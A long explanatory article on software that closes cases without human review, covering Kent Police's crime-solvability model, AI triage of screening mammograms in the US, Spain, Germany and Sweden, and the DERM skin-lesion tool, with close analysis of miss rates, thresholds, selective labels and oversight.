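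McFadzien and colleagues do not explain the drop. HMICFRS offers a partial reason, although it does not discuss the tool's results. Recorded crime in Kent rose by 34.7% in the year to March 2018, partly because the force had become better at recording it, and extra records of minor incidents would lower the share that the police solve. But this can account for only a small part of the drop. If the number of cases had grown by 34.7% and the number solved had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen from 15% in the test sample to about 11%. The actual rate was not much above 2%, since the police solved only a few of the cases that the tool did not allocate.

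HMICFRS also found that Kent was closing more investigations in which it had identified a suspect but the victim did not support further action. These made up 26.4% of all crimes in the year to March 2018, up from 23.4% the year before. The increase could have lowered the number of cases solved, but probably not by much among the allocated cases, because most of them needed the victim's support to pass.

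The scores still sorted the allocated cases in the right order. The police solved cases in the highest-scoring quarter 2.7 times as often as those in the lowest-scoring quarter. This is good evidence for the tool, and much stronger than the comparison between allocated and closed cases, because all of these cases went forward for investigation.

### How closing a case confirms the forecast

McFadzien and colleagues show the share of cases solved at each score, from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 the share is very small, as the model predicted. But the police did not go on to investigate most of those cases, and they rarely solve cases they do not investigate, so the share would be about as low even if the model were wrong about many of them.

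This is the selective labels problem from the opening section, in a form that is easy to overlook. The housing office had no outcome for the complaints it closed, but a police force records every closed case as unsolved. The records don't distinguish these cases from unsolved ones that detectives worked on for weeks. An analyst who used them to count misses would find only the closed cases that were solved some other way.

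McFadzien and colleagues report that police in Kent solved a small number of cases the tool had not allocated, mostly after new evidence led them to reopen the case. This evidence was often CCTV footage or a suspect's name, which an investigation might have found. The public-interest questions accounted for only a small minority of cases, though they were meant more to protect people than to raise the number of solved crimes.

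Retraining on such records can make the error permanent, as it could for the housing office. Assaults with a cooperative victim, footage and a witness but no named suspect score 0.15. Suppose, for illustration, that a force receives 400 of these cases a year and could solve 40 by showing the footage to local officers. The tool closes all 400. In four of them, somebody later names a suspect, and the police reopen the case and solve it. The records now show that the police solve 1% of such cases, when they could solve 10%. A new model trained on those records would score these cases even lower, and its designers would see only four of the 40 misses.

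Kent's first model used data from 2016, before the tool existed, so the tool's decisions could not have affected that data. But officers' decisions still did, because they were already choosing which cases to pursue. HMICFRS found that officers throughout the force were very likely to close an investigation if the victim was not fully engaged, often without meaningful further work and sometimes without contacting the suspect. The inspectors thought the force could have continued with some of these cases, and told it to make sure officers understood this.

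The weight for the victim's support may therefore partly reflect officers' habits. If officers tended to give up when a victim withdrew, the model would rate such cases as unlikely to be solved, even those that could have been. It would then recommend closing them, while the inspectorate was urging the force to pursue more of them. The inspectors' findings covered all kinds of crime, including domestic abuse, so it is unclear how strongly they apply to the minor assaults the tool scored.

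### Investigating the cases anyway

The solution is to investigate some cases regardless of their score. In the housing office, an inspector could often recognise a wrongly closed complaint by reading it. But rereading an assault file would show only what the police knew when they closed the case, so somebody has to collect the footage and talk to the suspect.

*Hold them or fold them* (McFadzien and Sherman, 2021) reports a test of the eight-question model on 788 randomly selected cases of minor, non-domestic violence. All of them went forward for full investigation, although the model would have screened out 428. McFadzien and Sherman describe it as the first published study to use a random selection of cases that would otherwise have gone uninvestigated. The police solved 22 cases, 19 of them among the 360 that the model recommended investigating.

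| | Test on 2016 records | Randomised test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 931 | 788 |
| Solved | 139 (15%) | 22 (2.8%) |
| Recommended for investigation | 289 | 360 |
| Solved among those recommended | 113 (39%) | 19 (5.3%) |
| Not recommended | 642 | 428 |
| Solved among those not recommended | 26 (4.0%) | 3 (0.7%) |
| Miss rate | 19% | 14% |

These results are the best evidence that the tool works. The police solved only three of the 428 low-scoring cases, and even allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be much above 2%. They had to investigate about 143 low-scoring cases to solve one, compared with 19 recommended cases. A force short of detectives could reasonably decide to assign them to other work.

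The police solved about 5% of the recommended cases in both studies, so the 2018 result looks less like an accident. The 39% from the 2016 records was therefore probably never a good guide to what the tool would achieve in use.

Whether the model's accuracy improved after the original tests depends on the measure. McFadzien and Sherman see an improvement, and the false omission rate did fall from 4% to 0.7%, but mostly because the share of cases that were solved had dropped to about a fifth of its earlier level. The miss rate is the fairer comparison, but it rests on three misses among 22 solved cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The study therefore cannot show whether the tool had become better or worse at keeping solvable cases. It had become worse at screening out unsolved ones, 55% of which fell below the threshold in the randomised test, compared with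 78% in the original.

The result also depends on how hard the officers tried. If they could see that a case had no suspect and spent only an hour on it, its failure is weak evidence of what a proper investigation would have found. Like all the other figures, the three misses count only cases that the police could solve. A victim might still have needed a visit or a referral even if no one could have identified the attacker, and the public-interest questions were meant to identify such cases.

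McFadzien and Sherman present the method as a "maintenance pathway", a check that a force can repeat for as long as it uses the tool. It would also provide reliable outcomes for retraining, since the sample includes low-scoring cases that someone has investigated. The drawback is that it needs a large sample. With so few solvable cases, 788 investigations were not enough to estimate the miss rate precisely, and a force would have to combine results over several years while crime, recording rules and staffing changed. To its credit, Kent Police helped fund the study even though the result could have embarrassed the force.

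### Which forces use it now

In March 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* page said the company had designed and built such models for four forces: Kent, Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset. McFadzien worked for the company when he published the Kent results. Each model uses the force's own data to identify which common, less serious crimes tend to get solved, so it could reproduce that force's habits in choosing which cases to pursue. The company says the tool allows honest conversations with victims whose cases are unlikely to progress.

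The list does not show that all four forces use the tool today. Gibbons reports in an undated article, *Algorithms help forces to focus resources on cases that have greater chance*, that Dyfed-Powys had put it into operation, which means the force went beyond inviting suppliers. It is unclear whether Kent still uses its own version.

Kent still sorts its cases early. Kent Police's *Force Management Statement 2026* (2026) describes an Investigation Management Unit that assesses incoming reports for risk, vulnerability and investigative opportunities, and checks their quality before the force allocates or files them. The force recorded 153,359 crimes in the year to March 2026. A desktop team dealt with 12,895 investigations between April 2025 and February 2026, freeing other officers for riskier and more complex ones.

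Inspection results suggest that Kent should not rely too heavily on supervisors to catch wrong closures. HMICFRS (2026) found effective supervision at the point of closure in 49 of 73 cases. The force had recorded the correct outcome in only 48 of 72 cases, and it had closed nine of the other 24 with enquiries still outstanding. Dedicated staff review every case that ends in a charge, caution or similar result, but the force checks only a sample of cases with other outcomes. These figures cover all types of crime and do not directly measure the tool's performance.

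Kent also plans to automate messages to victims and what it calls "selected outcomes", while keeping professional judgement in its decisions. It is filling some posts in the unit with twelve-month contracts because it expects to need fewer people there once the new systems are running.

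## Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Kent Police started with a threshold of 0.5 because that is the usual default. Researchers in breast screening have considered more carefully where to set the threshold. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular mammograms (breast X-rays). Fewer than 1% of the women turn out to have cancer, but in much of Europe two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) read every examination. Several companies sell software that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, so a programme could close the lowest-scoring examinations as normal and have radiologists read only the rest. If a closed examination contains a cancer, the woman gets a normal result, and the tumour can grow until it causes symptoms or until her next screening, often two years later.

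### The price of a miss

In decision theory, the threshold for closing a case without review depends on the cost of a miss, M, and the cost of a review, R. Closing a case costs nothing if it needed no action and M if it did, so a case with probability p of needing action costs p × M on average to close. The organisation should close the case when p × M is less than R, which makes the threshold for p equal to R / M.

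Suppose reading a mammogram costs £50 and missing a cancer costs £25,000 (both prices are invented). The threshold is 50 / 25,000, or 0.2%. If an examination has a 0.1% chance of showing cancer, leaving it unread costs £25 on average, so the programme should close it. At 0.4%, leaving it unread costs £100 on average, twice the price of reading it.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about two in a thousand of the examinations given a probability of 0.2% must contain a cancer. Kent's scores would not have met this requirement, since a score of 0.5 meant about one chance in eight. The rule also needs an agreed price for a miss, which is harder to get because the price has to cover extra treatment, pain and perhaps lost years of life. The woman also bears most of that £25,000, while the programme saves the £50.

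The rule also assumes that a reviewer would find the cancer. If radiologists catch only 80% of cancers, reading an examination prevents only 80% of the expected loss, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.25%. Radiologists also recall many healthy women for further tests, and the cost of a review should include the cost of those recalls.

### Two thresholds on 114,229 mammograms

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) calculated what different thresholds would have done at one centre, the University of California, San Francisco. They used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, to score 114,229 screening mammograms from 2006 to 2023. A tissue test confirmed cancer within twelve months of the screening in 864 cases (0.76%). Radiologists had caught 716 of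 these cancers and missed 148.

This design largely avoids the selective labels problem, because a radiologist had read even the lowest-scoring images and a year had passed in which missed cancers could be discovered. A hospital that closed cases automatically could not repeat the study on its new cases, because it would no longer know which cancers in the closed cases its radiologists would have caught.

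Bernstein and colleagues distinguish three versions of the false omission rate, all with the closed set as the denominator. The gross rate counts every cancer in the closed set. The net rate leaves out cancers that radiologists had also missed, since closing those examinations would have changed nothing. The adjusted net rate also gives credit for any extra cancers that radiologists might find among the examinations they still read. They might find more because they would have fewer images to read, a larger share of those images would contain cancer, and they would know that the software had not closed those examinations.

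| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations closed | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers in the closed set | 49 | 223 |
| Of those, caught by radiologists | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers that radiologists missed among the examinations still read | 129 | 66 |
| Extra cancers found if radiologists catch 30% of those | 39 | 20 |
| Change in missed cancers | −9 | +121 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
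| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Adjusted net false omission rate | −0.02% | 0.14% |

As with the housing complaints, the low base rate makes the percentages look reassuring. At the 0.20 threshold, the hospital would have missed 141 of the 716 cancers its radiologists had caught, about one in five. At 0.05, it would have missed 30, about one in 24.

Bernstein and colleagues say the lower threshold adds no missed cancers. That depends entirely on their assumption that radiologists would find 30% of the 129 cancers they had previously missed, a figure chosen as an illustration, not an estimate. At 30%, radiologists would find about 39 of those cancers, more than making up for the 30 lost. They would break even at about 23%. At 10%, the hospital would miss 17 more cancers than before. Bernstein and colleagues also tried 50% and 70%, and they say the true figure is unknown.

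At the higher threshold, even if radiologists found all 66 of the cancers they had missed among the remaining examinations, the hospital would still find 75 fewer cancers than it would without the software. Even perfect reading would leave a net loss at every threshold from 0.12 upward, where the software closes at least 61% of the examinations.

Comparing the totals this way also treats cancers as interchangeable. The 30 women with cancer whose mammograms no radiologist read would not be the same women as the 39 whose cancers radiologists newly found, and a programme would have to justify the exchange to the women it left worse off.

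Automatic closure would also have spared women without cancer from further tests, a benefit the table leaves out. Radiologists had recalled 2,444 of these women in the lower closed set and 5,803 in the higher one. However, Bernstein and colleagues warn that radiologists may recall more healthy women from the remaining examinations if they know the software has kept those examinations for review.

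The exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. They come from a single centre, and Mirai analysed only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists sometimes also had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. This difference would make the software look worse. Bernstein and colleagues propose replacing the assumed 30% with a measurement by having radiologists read the same images with and without the software at several thresholds. A regulator could then set the threshold where the adjusted net rate is zero.

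### The price hidden in a threshold

Fan and colleagues had earlier proposed judging such software by expected utility, a more general form of the cost rule. Bernstein and colleagues object that the values it needs are hard to define and hard to justify, economically or ethically. The objection is fair, but every threshold implies some trade-off between readings saved and cancers missed, even if the screening programme never states it.

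The threshold of 0.20 maximises Youden's J, a common statistical measure equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Bernstein and colleagues call this threshold "mathematically optimal". Maximising J gives the same weight to missing 1% of the cancers as to reading 1% of the healthy examinations. There are about 130 healthy examinations for every cancer, so one missed cancer counts the same as about 130 unnecessary readings. At £50 a reading, that is roughly £6,600 per cancer, about a quarter of the invented price above. In effect, the software closes every examination with a below-average chance of cancer. Kent's threshold for assaults was also roughly at the average.

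The cost rule does not work on raw Mirai scores, because they are not calibrated probabilities for these women. Half of the examinations scored above 0.08, although fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer. Among examinations scoring between 0.15 and 0.20, about 0.5% contained cancer. A hospital that applied the 0.2% threshold directly to the scores would close no cases, because every score was above 0.01. Before applying the threshold, it would have to look up how often cancer occurred at each score.

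The choice of threshold also has to account for the risk in the examinations nearest it, as well as the average risk across all those closed. In the figures that Bernstein and colleagues publish for each threshold, the net false omission rate stays below 0.2% until the software has closed 82% of the examinations. A manager who wanted to respect the 0.2% limit might stop there. But that rate is an average that includes many very safe examinations, so it can stay below 0.2% even when the examinations near the threshold are riskier. When the examinations are ranked by score, the chance that the next one contains a cancer radiologists would catch passes 0.2% at a score of about 0.07, when the software has closed only 46%. Raising the share closed from 46% to 82% would save about £2.1 million in readings but miss 140 more cancers, which at £25,000 each would cost £3.5 million.

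### The Córdoba trial

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, measured how radiologists performed on the examinations left to them, which Bernstein and colleagues had to assume. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes them in detail.

Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 took part in the trial during routine screening. A commercial program called Transpara put each examination in a category from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations in categories 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read those in categories 8 to 10 with the software's help. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without the software. The trial was paired, meaning that both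 strategies applied to every woman, so differences between groups of women could not affect the comparison. Because of this design, radiologists still read every woman's examination.

The cutoff between scores of 7 and 8 was planned from the start. *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, a copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives the hypothesis that reading only mammograms scored above 7 would cut the workload by more than half without making detection or recalls worse.

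| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The workload fell by 63.6%. Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested detection and recalls for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, here a relative 5%. Detection passed and also qualified as superior. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeds the margin, so they failed, although Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that they passed. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers.

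The standard readers found 11 cancers among the 19,917 examinations the software had closed, or about one per 1,800 examinations. These made up 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading detected. In Bernstein and colleagues' terms this is a net count, because it includes only cancers that human readers caught. The gross count would also include any cancers in the closed set that the readers missed.

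ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, flatters its software by comparing the 11 cancers with 54 that radiologists missed without AI (*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, 2026). The 54 are all the cancers that only the AI strategy found, but the standard strategy alone found 24, not 11. The other 13 were in examinations that radiologists read with the software's help but did not recall. The proper comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy. ScreenPoint Medical adds that in 91% of the 11 cases, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, so a programme with a single reader might have missed several of them too.

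The trial tested closure and computer assistance together, so the 54 extra cancers do not show that leaving examinations unread is harmless. All 54 were in examinations that radiologists read, since the AI strategy could not detect anything in the closed set. The assistance helped radiologists find enough extra cancers to make up for those missed through closure. If radiologists had used the software and also read categories 1 to 7, they might have found the 54 and most of the 11.

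A programme short of radiologists may still find the exchange worthwhile. If both readings of an examination cost £50, closing 19,917 examinations saves about £1 million, which makes financial sense unless a missed cancer costs more than about £90,000. That figure is an average across categories 1 to 7. Cancers are presumably more common in category 7 than in category 1, so closing only categories 1 to 6 might have caught some of the 11 missed cancers with modestly more reading.

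The balance was less favourable for tomosynthesis. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, although these made up fewer than half of the examinations closed. The software may be weaker on these images, or the standard readers may be better at seeing faint cancers in them. Detection stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, so the programme would save work there but would not find more cancers. Ordinary digital mammography accounted for the gain in detection and most of the rise in recalls.

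The AI strategy detected 10% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which are abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Some of the additional women diagnosed may have received treatment they did not need.

### German examinations tagged normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tagged examinations as normal but left them with the radiologists. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany from July 2021 to February 2023. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", which warned radiologists when they had judged an examination normal that the software rated highly suspicious.

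The radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their old program for the rest, so the examinations read without AI contained more cancers. After Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, while recalls stayed about the same.

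They then simulated closing every examination tagged normal. Detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group had recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged normal and found cancer in only 20 of them, so automatic closure would have spared about 94 healthy women a recall for each cancer it missed. As in Córdoba, most of the gain in detection would have remained because it came from examinations not tagged normal. The safety net alone led radiologists to 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed.

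The figure of 20 may be too low. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias. In the control group, where neither reader used the program to report the examination, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among the examinations tagged normal. The two groups differed in other ways, so the tag may not explain the whole gap, but a simulation based on radiologists who saw the tag is likely to understate how many cancers would be missed if these examinations were closed without review. Missing even 36 cancers would be a small loss compared with the 1,679 detected in the AI group.

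| | Share closed | Cancers in the closed set that readers caught | Per 10,000 closed | Share of all cancers readers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, threshold 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 7.3 | 4.2% |
| San Francisco, threshold 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 16.5 | 19.7% |
| Córdoba | 64% | 11 | 5.5 | 5.6% |
| PRAIM, both groups | 57% | 45 | 1.7 | 1.6% |

The software, the women and the readers all differed, so the table cannot be used to rank the software. But it shows that the share of examinations closed is a poor guide to the share of cancers missed. In the German figures, closing over half of the examinations misses a smaller share of cancers than closing about a third does in San Francisco. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which software could have cut human reading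 by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A screening programme therefore cannot adopt a threshold from another country, or from other software with a similar scale, without testing it on its own images.

Vara had used earlier German data to set its thresholds so that the software would tag about 60% of examinations as normal. That choice was about workload as much as risk, as was the hypothesis in Córdoba.

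### One reader in Sweden

In the strongest trial of AI in breast screening, Sweden's MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram. Software sent low-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection by 29% without increasing false positives.

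Unlike the Córdoba trial, MASAI was also able to measure interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. According to HealthDay (2026), the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's test for non-inferiority. With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the result is better evidence that the method did no harm than that it prevented interval cancers.

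Interval cancers are a valuable check because they come to light whether or not anyone read the mammogram. Kent Police would have had to investigate a closed assault to learn whether it was solvable, but a missed tumour often causes symptoms. These cancers are found late, though, sometimes after the woman's chances have worsened, and a slow-growing cancer may go undetected until the next screening.

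In MASAI, a radiologist read every low-risk examination and could notice what the software had missed. The trial therefore supports replacing the second reader, but it cannot settle whether software should read alone, although people sometimes cite it in support of that. The evidence for removing both readers comes from Córdoba and from simulations on images that people had read.

### Permission to leave an examination unread

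In September 2026, Vara received the first CE mark under the European Union's medical device rules for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. A product needs this certificate to be sold in the EU. MedTech Dive reports that the device is in Class IIb, which indicates medium to high risk, and that at least one radiologist must read every examination the software does not classify as normal. The certificate covers only organised screening, so doctors cannot use the software this way for women who come to them with symptoms.

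The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara bases its case on PRAIM, a study in which radiologists read every examination. The simulation of leaving examinations unread is relevant, but it is weaker evidence than a trial of what Vara can now sell, which is AI that clears mammograms without a radiologist.

Vara gives much of the credit for the certificate to a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, and each site's detection and recall rates, and it returns a site to full human reading if the numbers move outside set limits. This should catch a sudden failure, such as software that misreads images from a new machine, but a gradual rise in missed cancers would be much harder to see. A site that screens 40,000 women would normally find about 250 cancers. At the rate in PRAIM, closing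 57% of its examinations would miss about four. If the software deteriorated and missed twelve, the site's total would fall by eight more, while chance alone moves such a total up or down by 15 or more.

An audit sample would measure the misses directly, but it would have to be very large. Radiologists would need to read about 1,800 closed examinations to find one cancer at the Córdoba rate, and about 5,800 at the German rate. Vara's announcement mentions no such sample. A programme could combine a modest sample with a count of interval cancers, though the count would take years. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme stops reading low-risk examinations.

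The CE mark permits this use but does not require it, and Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt it immediately. Adoption depends on national guidelines, and most of those described here are still written for human readers. ECIBC, the European Commission's breast cancer initiative, conditionally recommends two readers rather than one. According to DocCheck, a German medical website, Germany requires two doctors to read each mammogram independently. Italian medical societies have gone further towards automation and want AI to decide whether one radiologist or two should read a mammogram, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

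Britain is testing a similar step in a trial called EDITH, which began inviting women in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 of them over three years. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the trial will examine whether most scans need only one specialist instead of two, and a specialist will still see every scan.

One radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram in the United States, so closing an examination automatically would remove its only reader. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never cleared autonomous AI for mammography, according to RT Medical, a Brazilian radiology website. ScreenPoint Medical warned in March 2026 that neither its FDA clearance nor its CE certificate covered the use of Transpara tested in the Córdoba trial.

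The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. Vara presents ATMON as a way to meet this requirement, but The Next Web notes that it applies to AI in medical devices only from 2 August 2028. Any programme that adopts the software will face the question of whether monitoring a site's overall numbers counts as oversight of examinations that nobody opens. It will also have to consider who is liable for a missed cancer, since that is normally the radiologist, and no radiologist reads a closed examination.

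## Skin lesions that software discharges from the urgent pathway

Some hospitals in England already let software clear photographs of suspected skin cancers on its own, a step breast screening programmes are still considering for mammograms. The London company Skin Analytics makes the program, which is called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy). If DERM classifies a mole or patch of skin as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent cancer pathway without any clinician looking at the images. In October 2026, DERM began going live across the 18 hospital trusts of south-east England, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*.

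The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and tests to use. It issues early value assessments for promising products whose evidence is incomplete, and it published one on DERM in May 2025. NICE allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence.

The main argument for DERM is a shortage of dermatologists. According to NICE, family doctors in the UK send dermatology services 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected cancer, but only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. In July 2024, 441,000 non-urgent referrals were waiting, and in 2021 at least ten NHS trusts had no consultant dermatologist.

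### From the referral to the letter

A family doctor who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to the urgent pathway, which should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. Some patients go straight to a face-to-face appointment, for instance because they have several suspicious lesions or have had skin cancer before. The others see a healthcare assistant, nurse or photographer, who photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens called a dermoscope.

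DERM cannot assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway, including those under hair, on mucous membranes, on the palms or soles, and around the nails. A dermatologist can usually assess these from photographs instead. Excluding them relies on the person taking the photographs to recognise unsuitable lesions. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, a record of comments on the draft guidance, one clinician warned that a healthcare assistant might not recognise an ulcerated lesion as unsuitable for DERM.

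The software then assigns the lesion to a category. According to NICE, the categories include three cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), some precancerous conditions and a few benign ones. If a lesion has features of more than one category, DERM assigns it to the most serious. The algorithm does not change with use, although the company releases new versions from time to time.

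A dermatologist reviews the images of any lesion that DERM labels as cancer or precancer, so a person can correct a false alarm. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient gets a letter with the result and "safety-netting" advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes. Some patients discharged from the urgent pathway still need a family doctor or a non-urgent clinic to treat a harmless lesion.

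The external group that assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that DERM could roughly halve the number of eligible lesions that go to a dermatologist. Since a quarter of lesions are ineligible, this would be a reduction of a little over a third across all lesions, close to the 30% that NHS England expects.

### What DERM misses

Between April 2020 and November 2023, DERM assessed 85,955 lesions in the NHS. NICE reports a sensitivity of 97% for all cancers and 95% for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common types. Those figures cover only the 27,747 lesions that a recent version of DERM assessed in hospital services and that had a usable final outcome. By the company's raw counts, DERM caught 3,608 of 3,708 cancers, including 631 of 664 melanomas. Melanomas made up 18% of the cancers but 33% of the 100 that DERM missed.

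Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists directly. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Study | Assessment | Cancers caught | Non-cancers cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005 | DERM | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) |
| DERM-005 | Dermatologists, from photographs | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |
| DERM-003 | DERM | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | 45.0% (39.5–50.6) |
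| DERM-003 | Dermatologists, in person | 93.8% (90.0–96.3) | 77.4% (72.4–81.8) |

NICE's committee pointed out that neither study tested for equivalence. Such a test, like the non-inferiority test in the Córdoba mammogram trial, has to rule out a difference larger than a preset margin. Overlapping intervals show only that a study could not distinguish the two methods, which is common in small studies. The DERM-005 figures are consistent with DERM missing four of 67 cancers and the dermatologists missing two. A co-author of that study, who declared his interest, told NICE that the study was designed to test how many harmless lesions DERM could clear. He argued that proving equal sensitivity would take a far larger study, which might be neither affordable nor ethical.

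The committee first wrote that it had found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. Later in the same document, it wrote that DERM "would not miss more cancers", which is a stronger claim than the studies support.

NHS England wanted NICE to use another measure, the negative predictive value, which is one minus the false omission rate. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, reports a negative predictive value of 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists who see melanoma about as often. The paper proposes 99% as a pragmatic target for such software.

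That target is too easy to meet, because so few of the lesions are melanomas. If 2.5% of them are, software that cleared half of all lesions could miss a fifth of the melanomas and still reach 99%. DERM does much better than that, but a worse product could also meet the target. The figure for dermatologists is also uncertain. Skin Analytics cites a review in which they missed 8% of melanomas when examining patients in person, and a later study in which they missed 27%.

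### Lesions that nobody biopsies

Only a biopsy, a laboratory test of a skin sample, can settle whether a lesion is cancer. Dermatologists biopsy lesions that worry them, but doing the same to thousands of harmless-looking moles to check the software would hurt people for little benefit. The outcome recorded for a discharged lesion is therefore usually someone's opinion. In DERM-003 it was one dermatologist's, which NICE regarded as a possible source of bias. If that dermatologist and DERM both mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, the study would count DERM as correct.

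Skin Analytics replied that a single dermatologist's diagnosis is the normal standard of care. This is true, but a comparison with normal care needs a way to find the cancers that normal care misses.

The larger dataset may have a related problem. Cancers made up 13% of the lesions with usable outcomes, while an independent evaluation at four NHS sites found cancer in about 8% of cases referred by family doctors. The sites and counting methods differed, but one would expect this gap if investigated lesions were more likely to have a recorded outcome. Any cancers the software missed among lesions without usable outcomes would lower its sensitivity. Another 100 missed cancers would reduce it from 97% to 95%.

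Some missed cancers are found when the patient returns with a lesion that has grown. The independent evaluation looked for patients who came back within six months and found no wrongful discharges by the dermatologists who had checked DERM's decisions, but six months is a short time for a slow-growing cancer. Matching discharged patients against the national cancer registry would be a better check. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists the registry as a possible source of data.

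### What a second reader adds

Early users of DERM had a dermatologist check the images of every patient it marked for discharge, a step called a second read. Skin Analytics can supply the dermatologist for £17 a case, on top of the £30 it charges for DERM's assessment.

The external assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a second read would raise this to about 98%. Out of 1,000 cancers, the number missed would fall from 50 to about 20.

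Second readers also keep many patients without cancer on the pathway. NICE reports that they overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed at two trusts. The independent evaluation, by the University of Surrey and the consultancy Unity Insights, found a rate of 36%. *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, which summarises the results, reports that second readers overturned 754 proposed discharges. Hospital dermatologists then reviewed these cases and discharged 307. Seven of the 754 patients had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinoma.

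The second read protected those seven patients, but dermatologists had to check about 2,100 proposed discharges to find them, or 300 for each cancer. At £17 a case, that is about £5,000 per cancer, excluding the cost of the extra hospital reviews. As with mammograms, whether this is worth paying depends on how much harm a missed cancer would do. Catching a melanoma would justify spending far more than catching a small basal cell carcinoma.

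The second readers did not simply accept DERM's advice, but their overturn rate is a poor guide to its errors, since fewer than 1% of the overturned cases were cancer. The evaluation describes the second readers as risk-averse. They had reason to be, because a dermatologist may have to answer for clearing a melanoma but faces few consequences for an unnecessary appointment.

But their caution used up much of the time that DERM was supposed to save. In a Skin Analytics case study of the pilot at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, DERM and a second reader together discharged 21% of patients, and the company expected that DERM could discharge up to 38% without the second read. A dermatologist still had to spend time on the 21% who were discharged. The company's dermatologists did the checking, which saved the hospital's own staff some time, but they come from the same small national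 workforce, so the shortage would remain if every hospital used second readers.

The evaluation estimated that DERM with a second read returned £1.70 for every £1 spent in hospitals, and that removing it could raise the return to £2.00. The evaluation also estimated that health outcomes would be slightly better without the second read, but this finding is weak because the evaluators had little data on what happens to people whose cancers are missed.

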